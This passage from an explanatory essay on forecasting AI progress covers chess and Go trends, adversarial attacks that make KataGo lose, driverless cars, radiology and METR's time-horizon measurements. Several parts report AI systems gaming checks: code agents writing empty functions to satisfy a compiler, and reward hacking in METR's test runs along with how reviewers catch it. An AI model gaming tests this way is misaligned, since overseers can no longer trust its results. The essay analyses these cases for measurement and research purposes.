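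Naam's figures are consistent with AI being useful for longer tasks. Suppose an agent succeeds at 46% of three-hour tasks, and a researcher spends 20 minutes checking each result and does the failed ones by hand. Delegating saves about an hour per task on average. That may be why, in a survey reported by Infobae, 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers preferred the newest internal model to the help of a mid-career engineer with a 2024 model.

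However, the saving depends on quick and reliable checking. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that people need a lot of effort to correct. If checking a three-hour task takes an hour and a half instead of 20 minutes, delegating it takes more time than it saves.

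## Success at games and slower progress in driving and medicine

Results in board games such as chess and Go can be checked quickly and reliably, because the rules determine who won when a game ends. Software now beats the best human players of both games. AI has advanced more slowly than many forecasters expected in driving and medicine, where a mistake can be rare or take years to discover.

### Chess

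Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two pioneers of AI research, predicted in a 1957 lecture that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took forty years for IBM's Deep Blue to beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ to 2½ in 1997. The extracts in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) show that Simon and Newell, who had no series of measurements to extend, relied on a handful of early programs and the speed of research at the time.

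In an email exchange a year after Deep Blue's win, Rapaport and Simon (1998) discussed where Simon's forecast had first appeared. Simon called the lecture's predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again. He was right that a computer would beat the world chess champion, but it happened thirty years later than he predicted.

Chess players use Elo ratings, in which a player rated *d* points above an opponent should score an average of 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) points per game, counting a draw as half a point. The expected score is 64% with a 100-point lead and 91% with a 400-point lead. The Swedish Chess Computer Association rates programs by playing them against each other. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* examined the best rating for each year from 1984 to 2018 and found very regular progress. The one notable jump, in 2008, equaled about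 four years of normal improvement and came partly from faster computers.

The best chess program of 1984 had an Elo rating of 1,631, according to *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, and by 2005 a program on an ordinary PC had passed the human level. If that level means Kasparov's rating of about 2,860, programs gained nearly 60 Elo points a year. At that pace, the ratio of points won to points lost against a fixed opponent doubles about every two years, so the ratio grows exponentially while Elo rises linearly.

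Chess is therefore a good example for people who trust trend lines, because the programs' playing strength rose for more than three decades and did not level off at the human level.

### Forecasts for Go

The chess programs looked many moves ahead, discarded the bad branches and scored the remaining positions, partly by the value of the pieces. IEEE Spectrum (2014) notes that this method also worked for draughts and Othello but not for Go. In Go, all stones are alike, and a stone's value depends on other stones, sometimes on the far side of the board. In 2014, programs still needed a head start of four stones against a professional.

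Forecasts of when a computer would beat the best human players varied enormously.

| Forecaster | Made in | Expected date |
|---|---|---|
| *The New York Times* | 1997 | 2097 or later |
| Feng-Hsiung Hsu, Deep Blue's chief engineer | 2007 | about 2017 |
| Hiroshi Yamashita, Go programmer | 2011 | 2015 |
| Rémi Coulom, Go programmer | 2014 | about 2024 |
| Nick Bostrom, philosopher | 2014 | about 2024 |

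Wei quotes the newspaper's remark in *Notch one more for computers*. Hsu's and Coulom's estimates, and a documentary director's view that computers might never succeed, come from a *Wired* article quoted in *The Mystery of Go* (2014).

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, by four games to one. In May 2017 it also beat Ke Jie, then ranked first in the world, as AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* records.

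Yamashita and Bostrom both extended a trend in the strength of Go programs, and Yamashita, who had three years' less data, came much closer. Progress slowed during those three years, which made Bostrom's forecast more pessimistic. Then AlphaGo arrived with a new method and far more funding. Brundage, in *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, quotes the president of the British Go Association calling its first win over a professional a "large, sudden jump in strength". Hsu's date was nearly right, but he doubted that Monte Carlo search, which examines a sample of possible continuations, would matter much, and AlphaGo relied on it.

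### How self-play works

AlphaGo learned partly from records of human games. A later DeepMind program, AlphaZero, started with only the rules and learned by playing itself. KataGo, a free Go program, learns in much the same way:

1. A neural network takes a board position and produces a probability for each possible move and an estimate of the chance of winning.
2. Before each move, the program explores promising moves and replies, using the network to evaluate the positions it reaches. Each step of this search counts as one "visit".
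3. The program plays both sides until the game ends, and the rules determine the winner.
4. Training adjusts the network so that its move probabilities come closer to the choices the search made, and its estimates of winning come closer to the actual results.
5. The adjusted network plays the next games.

The search usually picks better moves than the network would alone, so the network always has a slightly stronger player to imitate. Its opponent improves at the same rate, so the games never become too easy.

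This works only if the rules stay fixed, because otherwise lessons from the first million games would not apply to the next million. It must also be practical to simulate huge numbers of games. KataGo's training used the equivalent of more than 15,000 days, or about 41 years, on one graphics processor, but many processors can share the work and losing a game does no harm. The scoring also has to be automatic, because no person could judge so many games.

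In 2017 AlphaZero played 100 games of chess against Stockfish, a leading conventional program. It won 28 and drew 72, according to Built In's *The Evolution of Chess AI*. That is a score of 64%, or a lead of 100 Elo points, which is less than two years of progress at the earlier pace. AlphaZero's chess result was surprising mainly because the program had needed no human games or advice.

Video games are harder in some ways, because players act in real time and cannot see everything their opponents do. In 2019 DeepMind's AlphaStar reached grandmaster level at the strategy game StarCraft II, after learning from human games and then playing against many variants of itself. The same year, an OpenAI system beat the world champions at the team game Dota 2, though with a restricted choice of characters. AI Impacts (2020) estimates, however, that programs took about twenty years to go from beginner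 to high professional level at StarCraft, and over thirty to go from beginner to superhuman at draughts.

### Superhuman programs that lose to a weak player

All these results measure how well a program does against ordinary opponents. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, tested how KataGo would do against an opponent trained only to beat it. They trained a second program, the adversary, by having it play a fixed copy of KataGo repeatedly. This took about 14% as much computing power as KataGo's own training.

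The adversary won 97% of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than any human. At ten million visits per move, which can take more than an hour on an expensive home computer, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games.

The program that beats KataGo nevertheless plays Go so badly that amateurs beat it. It wins by getting KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then capturing the whole ring. KataGo typically estimates its own chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often changes that estimate only one move before the capture. People can learn the method too. One of the researchers, a Go expert, used it to win more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program online. He also won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose.

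KataGo had been public since 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals used it, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited this weakness before. Like Java's binary search, KataGo nearly always worked during years of ordinary use, until someone supplied the kind of input on which it failed. Because a Go rating is an average, it can be high despite such failures, but a program is correct only if it works on every input, including any that an attacker chooses.

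Repairing KataGo proved much harder than repairing binary search. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences. KataGo's developer had already started a small share of its training games from positions with these rings. The researchers also alternated for nine rounds between training a new adversary and training KataGo against it. Finally, they built a Go program with a different kind of neural network, a vision transformer, in case the old design caused the weakness. They then trained new adversaries against each defence.

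| Defence | New adversaries' best win rate at 512 visits | At 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions | 91% | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 81% | 42% |
| Different network design | not reported | 78% |

The two columns come from different adversaries, and the first row also covers two versions of KataGo. The 91% came from a new attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and the rules then stop it from recapturing. Nearly all the other successful attacks were variations on the ring. A human player sees immediately that a slightly longer ring is in the same danger, but KataGo had to learn each variation almost from scratch.

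The defences did stop the old adversaries almost completely, and new attacks needed more computing power or won less often. The adversary that won 81% of its games after the nine rounds managed only 4% when KataGo searched eight times as much. Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually protect a Go program fully, but finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing power as defending against them.

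The fix for binary search took one line and worked for every list because the program's method is written down and a programmer can reason about it. KataGo's method is spread over millions of numbers in a network. An AI system that writes code is also such a network, but the code it writes is not. A proof tool can check that code on all inputs, even if the system that wrote it has blind spots. Those blind spots matter more when the main check on the code is another network, as when a company relies on AI to review its pull requests.

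### Self-driving cars

In August 2016 Ford said it would have fully autonomous cars in commercial ride services by 2021. A month later John Zimmer, a co-founder of the taxi company Lyft, predicted that such cars would provide most of Lyft's rides within five years. By the end of 2021, neither had happened.

By late 2026, driverless taxis were an ordinary service in parts of the United States. Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project, was operating commercially in 13 metropolitan areas by 1 September (Herger 2026, *4 Million Trips Per Month?*). In late October, it was adding nearly 250 square miles of coverage in five areas within a week (Lambert 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). California had 1,528,823 driverless rides in September, about 51,000 a day (Hubbard 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles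 Are Piling Up*). The forecasts of the mid-2010s were wrong about the date and the scale, but people who concluded that driverless cars would never work were wrong too.

Rare events are one reason for the delay. American roads have roughly one death per 100 million miles of driving. To show with 95% confidence that its cars are at least that safe, a company must drive them about 300 million miles even if they never have a fatal crash, because a car exactly as dangerous as the average would have a 5% chance of getting that far without one. Simulated driving is cheaper, but a simulator contains only the situations and behaviour that its programmers put into it.

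An accident in San Francisco in October 2023 shows the kind of rare situation a simulator might miss. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a company owned by General Motors. The car hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. She was badly injured. California suspended Cruise's permits that month, and the accident contributed to General Motors' decision to stop funding the robotaxis the following year. When a Go program meets a strange position, it only loses a game, which can then be used to train it.

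Companies also have to get permission to operate and pay for the harm their cars do, so they expand one area at a time. Good driving alone does not make a taxi service profitable. Hubbard reports that Waymo's cars had no passenger for nearly half of their miles in California. Human taxi drivers also travel empty between fares, but a benchmark of driving skill would not measure this cost.

### Radiology

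In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies much of modern AI, said hospitals should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans. He expected AI to do better than them within five years, but said it might take ten.

Ten years later, radiologists are doing well. *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that American radiologists earned an average of $571,000 in 2025. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that radiology employment will grow 5% from 2024 to 2034, compared with 3% for all occupations, according to *This job has become the ultimate case study* (Eadicicco, 2026). That projection could also turn out to be wrong.

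Radiologists have adopted AI more than most other doctors have. Of the 1,357 AI-enabled medical devices that the US Food and Drug Administration had approved by early 2026, 1,041 were for radiology. Radiologists use AI to decide which scans are urgent, improve images and summarise reports. Outside radiology, Assodigitale's *L'IA non sostituisce i radiologi, ma ne trasforma profondamente il lavoro* (2026) describes an analysis of 43 clinical trials in which colonoscopies with AI found more polyps than those without it.

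Employment figures do not show whether Hinton was wrong about how well machines can read scans. According to Al Bayan's *توقّعوا نهايتهم فارتفعت رواتبهم..مهنة تهزم نبوءات الذكاء الاصطناعي*, he later said he had meant one task, not the whole profession. Radiologists also examine patients, discuss cases with other doctors and interpret scans using the patient's history. Al Bayan adds that AI made scans faster and cheaper, so doctors ordered more of them. Staff must also operate the scanners, and Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, puts the San Francisco Bay Area's shortage of imaging technologists at 600.

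A doctor can still help even with a task that a machine does better. Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist at Stanford University, imagines a system that finds 95% of the nodules in lung scans when radiologists find 90%. If their misses were independent, both would miss only 0.5% of nodules. The real figure would probably be higher, because faint nodules are hard for anyone to see and a doctor may wrongly overrule the machine. But as long as the two make different mistakes, a hospital has a reason to pay for both.

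Approval also takes time. An engineer whom Eadicicco interviewed estimated about eight years from development through clinical testing to approval. At that speed, a tool begun on the day of Hinton's remark would have reached hospitals in about 2024. Someone must also be legally responsible for a missed tumour, and hospitals are used to that being a doctor. It is hard to say how much of the delay is due to these rules and how much to the technology, since the rules also limit how much anyone can learn about how the technology would perform unsupervised.

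### Which of these does programming resemble?

The conditions for self-play provide a way to compare programming with the other domains.

| | Go | Driving | Radiology | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | yes | traffic laws, but not other people's behaviour | anatomy changes little, but scanners and treatments change | the language, but not what the customer wants |
| Cheap practice | yes | only in simulation | only on past scans | yes, if the program can run in isolation |
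| Automatic score | yes | crashes are easy to count but rare | often needs a biopsy or years of follow-up | yes, if someone has written good tests or a specification |
| Harm from a mistake in use | a lost game | injury or death | a missed disease | anything from a wrong colour to a disaster |

The case for treating programming as a game is strong for the part of the job that starts with a specification. A computer can run a program thousands of times in isolation, where a crash does no harm. Programmers can create rare situations on purpose, by supplying an empty list or a list with two billion entries, whereas a car company may have to wait years for a particular kind of accident. In one respect, a proof checker gives better feedback than the rules of Go, because it can confirm that a program meets its specification for every possible input, while the rules apply only to the moves that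 the two players made. These conditions suit training by trial and error. They all apply in programming contests, where software has already beaten the best people.

Some larger programming jobs, like toy problems, resemble games in having a clear standard for judging the result. When Sumner's agents translated Bun, the old program and its test suite defined the right behaviour for half a million lines of code.

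The opposing argument is that somebody has to write the rules before a game can start. Simon and Newell made a related distinction in 1957. They called a problem well-structured if people could state it explicitly and in numbers and solve it by known, practical methods of calculation. A problem could fail this test because it involved words, its goal was vague, or no practical method existed. Language models have removed much of the difficulty with words, and they can often find a solution without a known method. Vague goals are still a difficulty because, as Brooks argued, customers often have to try a program before they know what they want.

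A precise rule can also be the wrong one. Before their ring attack, Wang and colleagues trained an adversary that beat KataGo, playing without search, by getting it to pass too early. The adversary then had more points under the computer rules, but two human players would have agreed that its scattered stones were dead and given KataGo the game. AI systems that write code have found equivalent tricks, such as the empty functions that satisfied Bun's compiler. Training by trial and error is very good at finding these tricks, so a weak check does more damage as the training gets better.

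Maintenance is also hard to practise. An AI system can make a change in minutes, but it takes much longer to find out whether the change makes the next five years of work easier. Researchers could simulate some of this by giving agents a long series of change requests for the same program, but they would have to invent the requests, and real ones depend on customers, competitors and laws that change over time. METR's findings on maintainers' reviews and on tasks that need judgement also suggest that this side of the job is harder for models than passing tests.

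Programming therefore resembles both games and medicine, and forecasters should specify which part of it they are predicting. Chess and Go are the better guide to writing a program for a given specification, but radiology is the better guide to the whole job, because software can improve enormously at one measured task while the rest of the work still needs people and may even grow.

But progress in programming should meet less resistance than progress in medicine or driving. Most software needs no licence, its sellers usually disclaim liability for errors, and a company can send a new version to every customer in a day and withdraw it the next. A business that can tolerate occasional mistakes can use AI-written code as soon as it saves money. Software for aircraft and pacemakers, however, is regulated and can fail in rare but deadly ways, so AI will probably take longer to be accepted there,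 even if it writes code of the same quality.

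## How the best-known trend line for AI programming is made

METR rates AI systems that write software by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long the tasks take a skilled person. This length is called the system's time horizon, and METR's chart of time horizons has become the best-known trend line in AI. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes researchers and Wall Street investors searching the chart for signs that progress is slowing or speeding up. METR has about 30 staff and gets its money mainly from private philanthropies, though AI companies give it free computing credits.

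People often compare the chart with Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubles at a regular pace. Unlike a count of components, a time horizon is a statistical estimate, as the statisticians Nguyen and Fithian point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026). The estimate depends on which tasks METR chose, whom it timed and what curve it fitted.

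### Tasks and human times

The method comes from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), in which Kwa and colleagues at METR combined two collections of tasks, RE-Bench and HCAST, with 66 new shorter ones. Most of the tasks come from software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. A short task might be to find a fact that anyone can look up with a search engine in a few minutes. One long task is to write code that matches payments and avoids duplicates when transactions arrive from different time zones and in different currencies. Its instructions run to 3,000 words, and experts took 23 hours and 37 minutes on average, according to Marcus in *The latest AI scaling graph*. Every task comes with a program that scores the result, so all are verifiable.

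METR hires people to do the tasks and times them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes them as skilled professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, most of whom went to one of the world's top 100 universities. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI systems, and METR asks them to work as fast as they can.

About four people usually attempt each task. METR takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. For two people, this is the square root of the product of their times. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours, which is twice the shorter time and half the longer one. For 29% of the tasks, METR has no usable measurement, for example because too few people succeeded, so it uses an expert's estimate instead.

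### From test runs to a time horizon

METR connects each model to an agent program that lets it use tools, and adjusts the setup on a small separate set of tasks. It then runs the model six times on every task in the main set. Reviewers examine suspicious runs for reward hacking (getting a passing score without really doing the task) and correct the scores where necessary.

The next step is to fit a curve to the results. METR's original formula is

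ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *α* − *β* log₂(*t*)

Here *p* is the probability that the model completes a task that takes a person *t* minutes, and ln is the natural logarithm. A higher *α* means a stronger model. The slope *β* determines how sharply success falls each time task length doubles. METR chooses the *α* and *β* that best fit the model's successes and failures. It gives less weight to tasks from large families of similar tasks, so that twenty variants of one puzzle cannot dominate the result.

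At the 50% time horizon, *p* / (1 − *p*) is 1 and its logarithm is zero. Calling that horizon *h*, we can rewrite the formula as

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *β* log₂(*h* / *t*)

Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 240 minutes and a slope of 0.6. For 80% success, *p* / (1 − *p*) is 4, and ln 4 is 1.386. Dividing by 0.6 gives 2.31 doublings, so the 80% horizon is shorter by a factor of 2^2.31, or about 5, which makes it about 48 minutes.

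| Time the task takes a person | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 92% |
| 48 minutes | 80% |
| 2 hours | 65% |
| 4 hours | 50% |
| 8 hours | 35% |
| 16 hours | 23% |

Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were typically about a fifth as long as 50% horizons and grew at a similar rate. For 99% success, the same formula gives a horizon of just over one minute. METR does not publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would require many more very short tasks and a few faulty tasks could ruin the result. If the scorer for one task in a hundred rejects correct answers, even a perfect programmer cannot score above 99%.

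A four-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people four hours. AI agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. The model's 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks, and its chance of success can differ greatly from one task to the next. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes when METR examined its results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. It always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

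Finally, METR plots each leading model's horizon on a logarithmic axis against its release date and fits a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time. METR calculates the horizons without using the release dates, so the method does not force the points to lie near a line. Nguyen and Fithian criticise other parts of the method but do not challenge the exponential growth.

### The published values

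The original paper put Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon at around 50 minutes and the doubling time since 2019 at about seven months, with signs of faster growth in 2024. In January 2026, METR released a revised version, Time Horizon 1.1, which added 73 tasks and removed 15, for a total of 228. It also changed some task descriptions and human completion times. The number of tasks that take people at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31.

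| Model | Horizon on the old tasks | Horizon on the new tasks | Confidence interval on the new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 min | 3.5 min | 1.6–6.9 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 min | 60 min | 32–106 min |
| o3 | 94 min | 121 min | 74–201 min |
| GPT-5 | 138 min | 214 min | 117–480 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 min | 320 min | 170–729 min |

The doubling time depends on which models the line includes. The last column below converts the new doubling times into growth per year.

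| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth per year, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

In March 2026 METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had affected its measurements, so its later figures are not strictly comparable with these. It put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. When it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its set of tasks.

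### The update of November 2026

METR needed longer tasks, which Kinniment and colleagues added in the update of 20 November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The same report gives a doubling time of roughly 3.6 months, which means tenfold growth in a year.

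These two figures fit METR's older ones. If a working week is 40 hours, the horizon grew about 11-fold between GPT-5, released in August 2025, and GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, doubling about every 3.7 months. The comparison is rough because the tasks changed in between and "about a week" could cover a wide range.

The update also included tasks that need judgement and have no automatic scorer. In one, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people, according to Newsroom America. In another, models designed new tests of AI systems. METR's staff found none of the designs useful, but press accounts differ on how badly the models did. Faisal reports that no model met METR's bar on work that needs judgement, while Newsroom America reports that METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, compared with "clearly below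 the bar" a year earlier. That rating and the staff's verdict could both be right if a design can pass the bar without being worth using.

Nobody can calculate a doubling time from verdicts like these. Matt Putz, a METR researcher, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. The 3.6-month figure therefore measures progress on verifiable tasks.

### Errors in the level

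Some errors would multiply every horizon by the same factor. If all of METR's human times were twice as long as they should be, every horizon would be too, but the doubling time would still be right. A forecast of when software reaches a given horizon would be off by one doubling time, or about four months at the recent pace.

The choice of people to time is a likely source of such an error. Witkin complains in *Against the METR graph* that METR relies on an exceedingly small and biased sample of its peers. This sample could bias the times in either direction. Graduates of leading universities may be faster than the average programmer, but METR thinks its times are probably too long because they came to each task knowing nothing about it. METR compares a two-hour task to what a new employee or a freelancer could do in two hours, and someone who already knows the project would need less time.

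Counting only successful attempts has the opposite effect. Suppose four people try a task, two finish in three hours, and the other two give up after ten. METR would record three hours, although the typical person needs longer. A model with a 50% success rate on this task would match the people METR hired, half of whom succeeded.

The software used to run a model can also affect its measured horizon. When METR moved from its own system, Vivaria, to Inspect, it tested five models on the old tasks with both. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose from 122 to 164 minutes, while GPT-4o's fell from 9.2 to 6.0 minutes. METR thinks GPT-4o and o3 performed slightly better with Vivaria's agent program. On the new tasks, the three models tested with both systems had nearly the same horizons on each. METR attributes most of the differences between its two sets of estimates to the tasks and to chance.

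Reward hacking can have a larger effect. Suppose a model passes 60% of its eight-hour tasks, but a third of those passes exploited a weakness in the scorer, so its legitimate success rate is 40%. With a slope of 0.6, counting every pass gives a horizon of 12.8 hours, and counting only the legitimate ones gives 5.0 hours. METR uses language models and keyword searches to find suspicious runs, which several people then review. It has also removed or rewritten tasks that were easy to exploit. If reviewers missed the same share of cheating in every model, the doubling time would hardly change, but if newer models cheat more often or in ways that are harder to detect, the line would be too steep.

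Chance produces the most visible errors in the level. Claude Opus 4.6's interval of 5 to 66 hours spans almost four doublings, or more than a year of progress at the recent pace. David Rein of METR, whom Lee quotes, wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Running each task more than six times would not help much, because a model tends to get the same result on a given task every time. METR needs more tasks, especially long ones. When it went from 14 long tasks to 31, the upper end of Claude Opus 4.5's interval fell from 4.4 times the model's estimated horizon to 2.3 times.

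### Errors in the slope

Large errors in individual horizons can have little effect on the slope because the line covers such a wide range. The horizon doubled 6.5 times between GPT-4, at 3.5 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5, at 320 minutes. If the last figure were 50% too high, the true number of doublings would be 5.9, and the doubling time would be only about 10% longer. If the two models were only two doublings apart, the same error would make the doubling time about 40% longer. Claims that progress has sped up in the last few months are therefore much less reliable than claims about several years.

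Revising the tasks partly tested this. Horizons of individual models changed by as much as 57%, but the doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because both calculations used the same old horizons for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which METR never retested. For models since 2023, the doubling time fell by about a fifth, because the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 went down and those for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 went up, making the line steeper. METR had no rigid rule for selecting tasks, and it thinks the new ones probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

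The choice of starting year affects estimated growth more than the revision did. With the new tasks, growth is 3.6-fold a year if the line begins in 2019 and 17-fold if it begins in 2024. Both figures are correct, so a single exponential does not describe all the data very well. A forecaster who quotes one doubling time should say why the period behind it is relevant. The shorter period better reflects current training methods, but it includes fewer models and is more affected by the errors at the top of the chart.

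Errors that grow with the length of the task would also change the slope. Such errors are a real possibility because METR measured human times for only five of the 31 long tasks and estimated the rest. Suppose its times are right for one-hour tasks, but the tasks it lists at 16 hours really take eight. A rise from one hour to 16 then looks like four doublings when there were really three. If that rise took 16 months, the doubling time appears to be four months but is really 5.3. The tasks in the November update take even longer, and few organisations would pay several experts to spend weeks on the same task just to time them.

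A shortage of difficult tasks also makes recent growth hard to measure. To find where a model's success falls to 50%, METR needs plenty of tasks that the model fails. Lee notes that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, so the apparent acceleration in early 2026 could have been a statistical artefact. A doubling time of 3.6 months (about 110 days), measured with longer tasks, is some evidence that rapid growth was real, although it is longer than the 89 days in METR's January table. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (March 2026), a METR staff member doubted that colleagues could create software tasks quickly enough to measure agents' true horizons through the end of the year.

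The trend at 80% success is less certain than the trend at 50%. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives Claude Opus 4.5's 80% horizon on the old tasks as only 27 minutes, about the same as older models. Its 50% horizon was nearly 11 times as long, rather than the usual five times, because METR's original formula fits a separate slope for each model and the slope for Opus 4.5 was unusually shallow.

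That shallow slope may be partly noise. In a 2026 research note for METR, Barry tried using the same slope for all models. Nguyen and Fithian found that this version predicted results on tasks left out of the fitting better than METR's formula on 11 of 12 measures. With a shared slope of 0.6, Claude Opus 4.5's 80% horizon would be 58 minutes instead of 27. But a shared slope makes the 80% horizon a fixed fraction of the 50% horizon, so the two must grow at the same rate. The shared-slope version therefore cannot show whether reliability is improving more slowly, as Naam argues from company data.

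### What a longer horizon means

Marcus praises the care that went into METR's tasks but thinks the chart is flawed because it measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person. Tasks that are hard for people can be easy for computers, and vice versa. A person needs hours to add up ten thousand numbers, which a computer does instantly. Counting the letters in "strawberry" takes a person a few seconds, but language models became notorious for getting it wrong.

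On METR's own tasks, human time predicts difficulty for AI fairly well. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how difficult each of the 228 tasks was for 26 AI models and found that difficulty rose with human time overall. Human time predicts the difficulty of any single task much less well, as GPT-5's mixture of certain successes and certain failures shows. It is also of little use for judging other kinds of work. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, but at different levels, and expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

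A related criticism is that equal steps on the chart may not be equal steps in ability. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that benchmark scores may only rank models, not measure how much better one is than another. The time horizon may have the same problem, even though minutes are a proper unit. A two-hour task is twice as long as a one-hour task, but there may be no definite amount by which it is harder.

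Nguyen and Fithian tested this by replacing the straight line in METR's formula with a flexible curve:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *α* − *β* *f*(log₂ *t*)

The function *f* converts the time a task takes a human into its difficulty for AI. It can bend but never go down, and it is the same for all models. If METR's assumption were right, *f* would be a straight line. The estimated *f* is close to straight for most task lengths but nearly flat between two and 30 minutes, so a 30-minute task is not much harder for AI than a two-minute one.

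In an invented example, a model succeeds at half of its three-minute tasks. With METR's straight line and a slope of 0.6, it would succeed at only 12% of 30-minute tasks. But if going from three minutes to 30 adds only as much difficulty as half a doubling does elsewhere, it would succeed at 43% of them. A very small improvement would bring that to 50%, raising the model's horizon tenfold. Another tenfold rise, from 30 minutes to five hours, would take a much larger improvement.

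AI progress may have been slower than the chart suggests in 2023 and 2024, when horizons crossed most of the flat region. By Lee's figures, the best horizon took 21 months to rise from four minutes, with GPT-4 in March 2023, to 40 minutes, with OpenAI's o1 in December 2024. It then rose ninefold, to about six hours with GPT-5.2, in only 12 months. If Nguyen and Fithian are right, the second rise was the harder one, so their correction makes the recent acceleration in ability look larger.

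The flat region matters to anyone who uses the doubling time to measure the general speed of AI progress, or who assumes that the next tenfold rise will be as easy as an earlier one. Someone who only wants to know when software will complete week-long tasks of the kind METR uses can mostly ignore it, because human time is the right unit for that question, regardless of how well it measures ability.

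Witkin's main objection is that METR's tasks are unrealistic. He quotes the original paper's list of ways they differ from ordinary work. A computer scores every task, which limits how open-ended it can be. No task involves working with or competing against other agents, few require using a limited resource economically, and a single mistake rarely has severe consequences. Witkin concludes that it is hard to say what of substance we can learn from the chart. That goes too far, since completing a day's worth of well-specified programming is useful, and much of the translation of Bun was work of this kind. But he is right that the chart cannot show when AI will be able to replace most office workers, and METR says that an eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI can automate all jobs.

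Most of these differences affect the level of the horizon for real work. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* found that models did much worse on messier, less structured tasks. If that gap stays the same size, horizons for messy work are shorter but double just as quickly. The gap may grow, however, because developers train models on tasks that a computer can score. All of METR's original tasks are of that type, so a chart made only from them could not show the gap growing.

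The horizon can also understate what AI can do. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* mentions agents that wrote a web browser or a compiler from a very clear specification, work that would take people weeks or months. The results were imperfect but better than the agents' measured horizons suggested. This may be partly because such projects can be divided into pieces. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could do them at once. Sumner's agents translated Bun's 1,448 files in parallel, so the job is shorter on METR's scale than the three engineer-years he estimated. It is hard to say how much shorter, because the translated files also had to work together, and getting them to do so took most of the 11 days.

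## Whether a trend line can be extended into the future

Extending METR's chart to the date when AI could complete a month-long task takes little arithmetic. In the spring of 2026, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview completed some tasks of roughly 16 hours, according to Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*. A working month is about 167 hours, a twelfth of a 2,000-hour year. Getting from 16 hours to 167 takes log₂(167/16), or about 3.4, doublings. That would take 12 months if the doubling time is 3.6 months, the pace of METR's November 2026 measurements, or 24 months if it is seven months, METR's first estimate for the period since 2019.

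The slope of the past trend seems fairly reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated the trend line to allow for uncertainty in the human times, including failed attempts and tasks that nobody finished. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons were much less certain. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would change them by a factor of 2.3, which would shift the projected date for month-long tasks by about four months at the faster pace and eight at the slower one. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had timed stronger people on the harder tasks, which would also affect the slope.

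A reliable slope for the past still leaves open whether the next few doublings will take as long as the last few.

### A sigmoid through the same points

The best-known attempt to show that they won't is *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, which Haosen Ge, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani of the University of Pennsylvania published in February 2026. They used METR's horizons for 15 models, each the best at its release, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. Through these points they drew a sigmoid:

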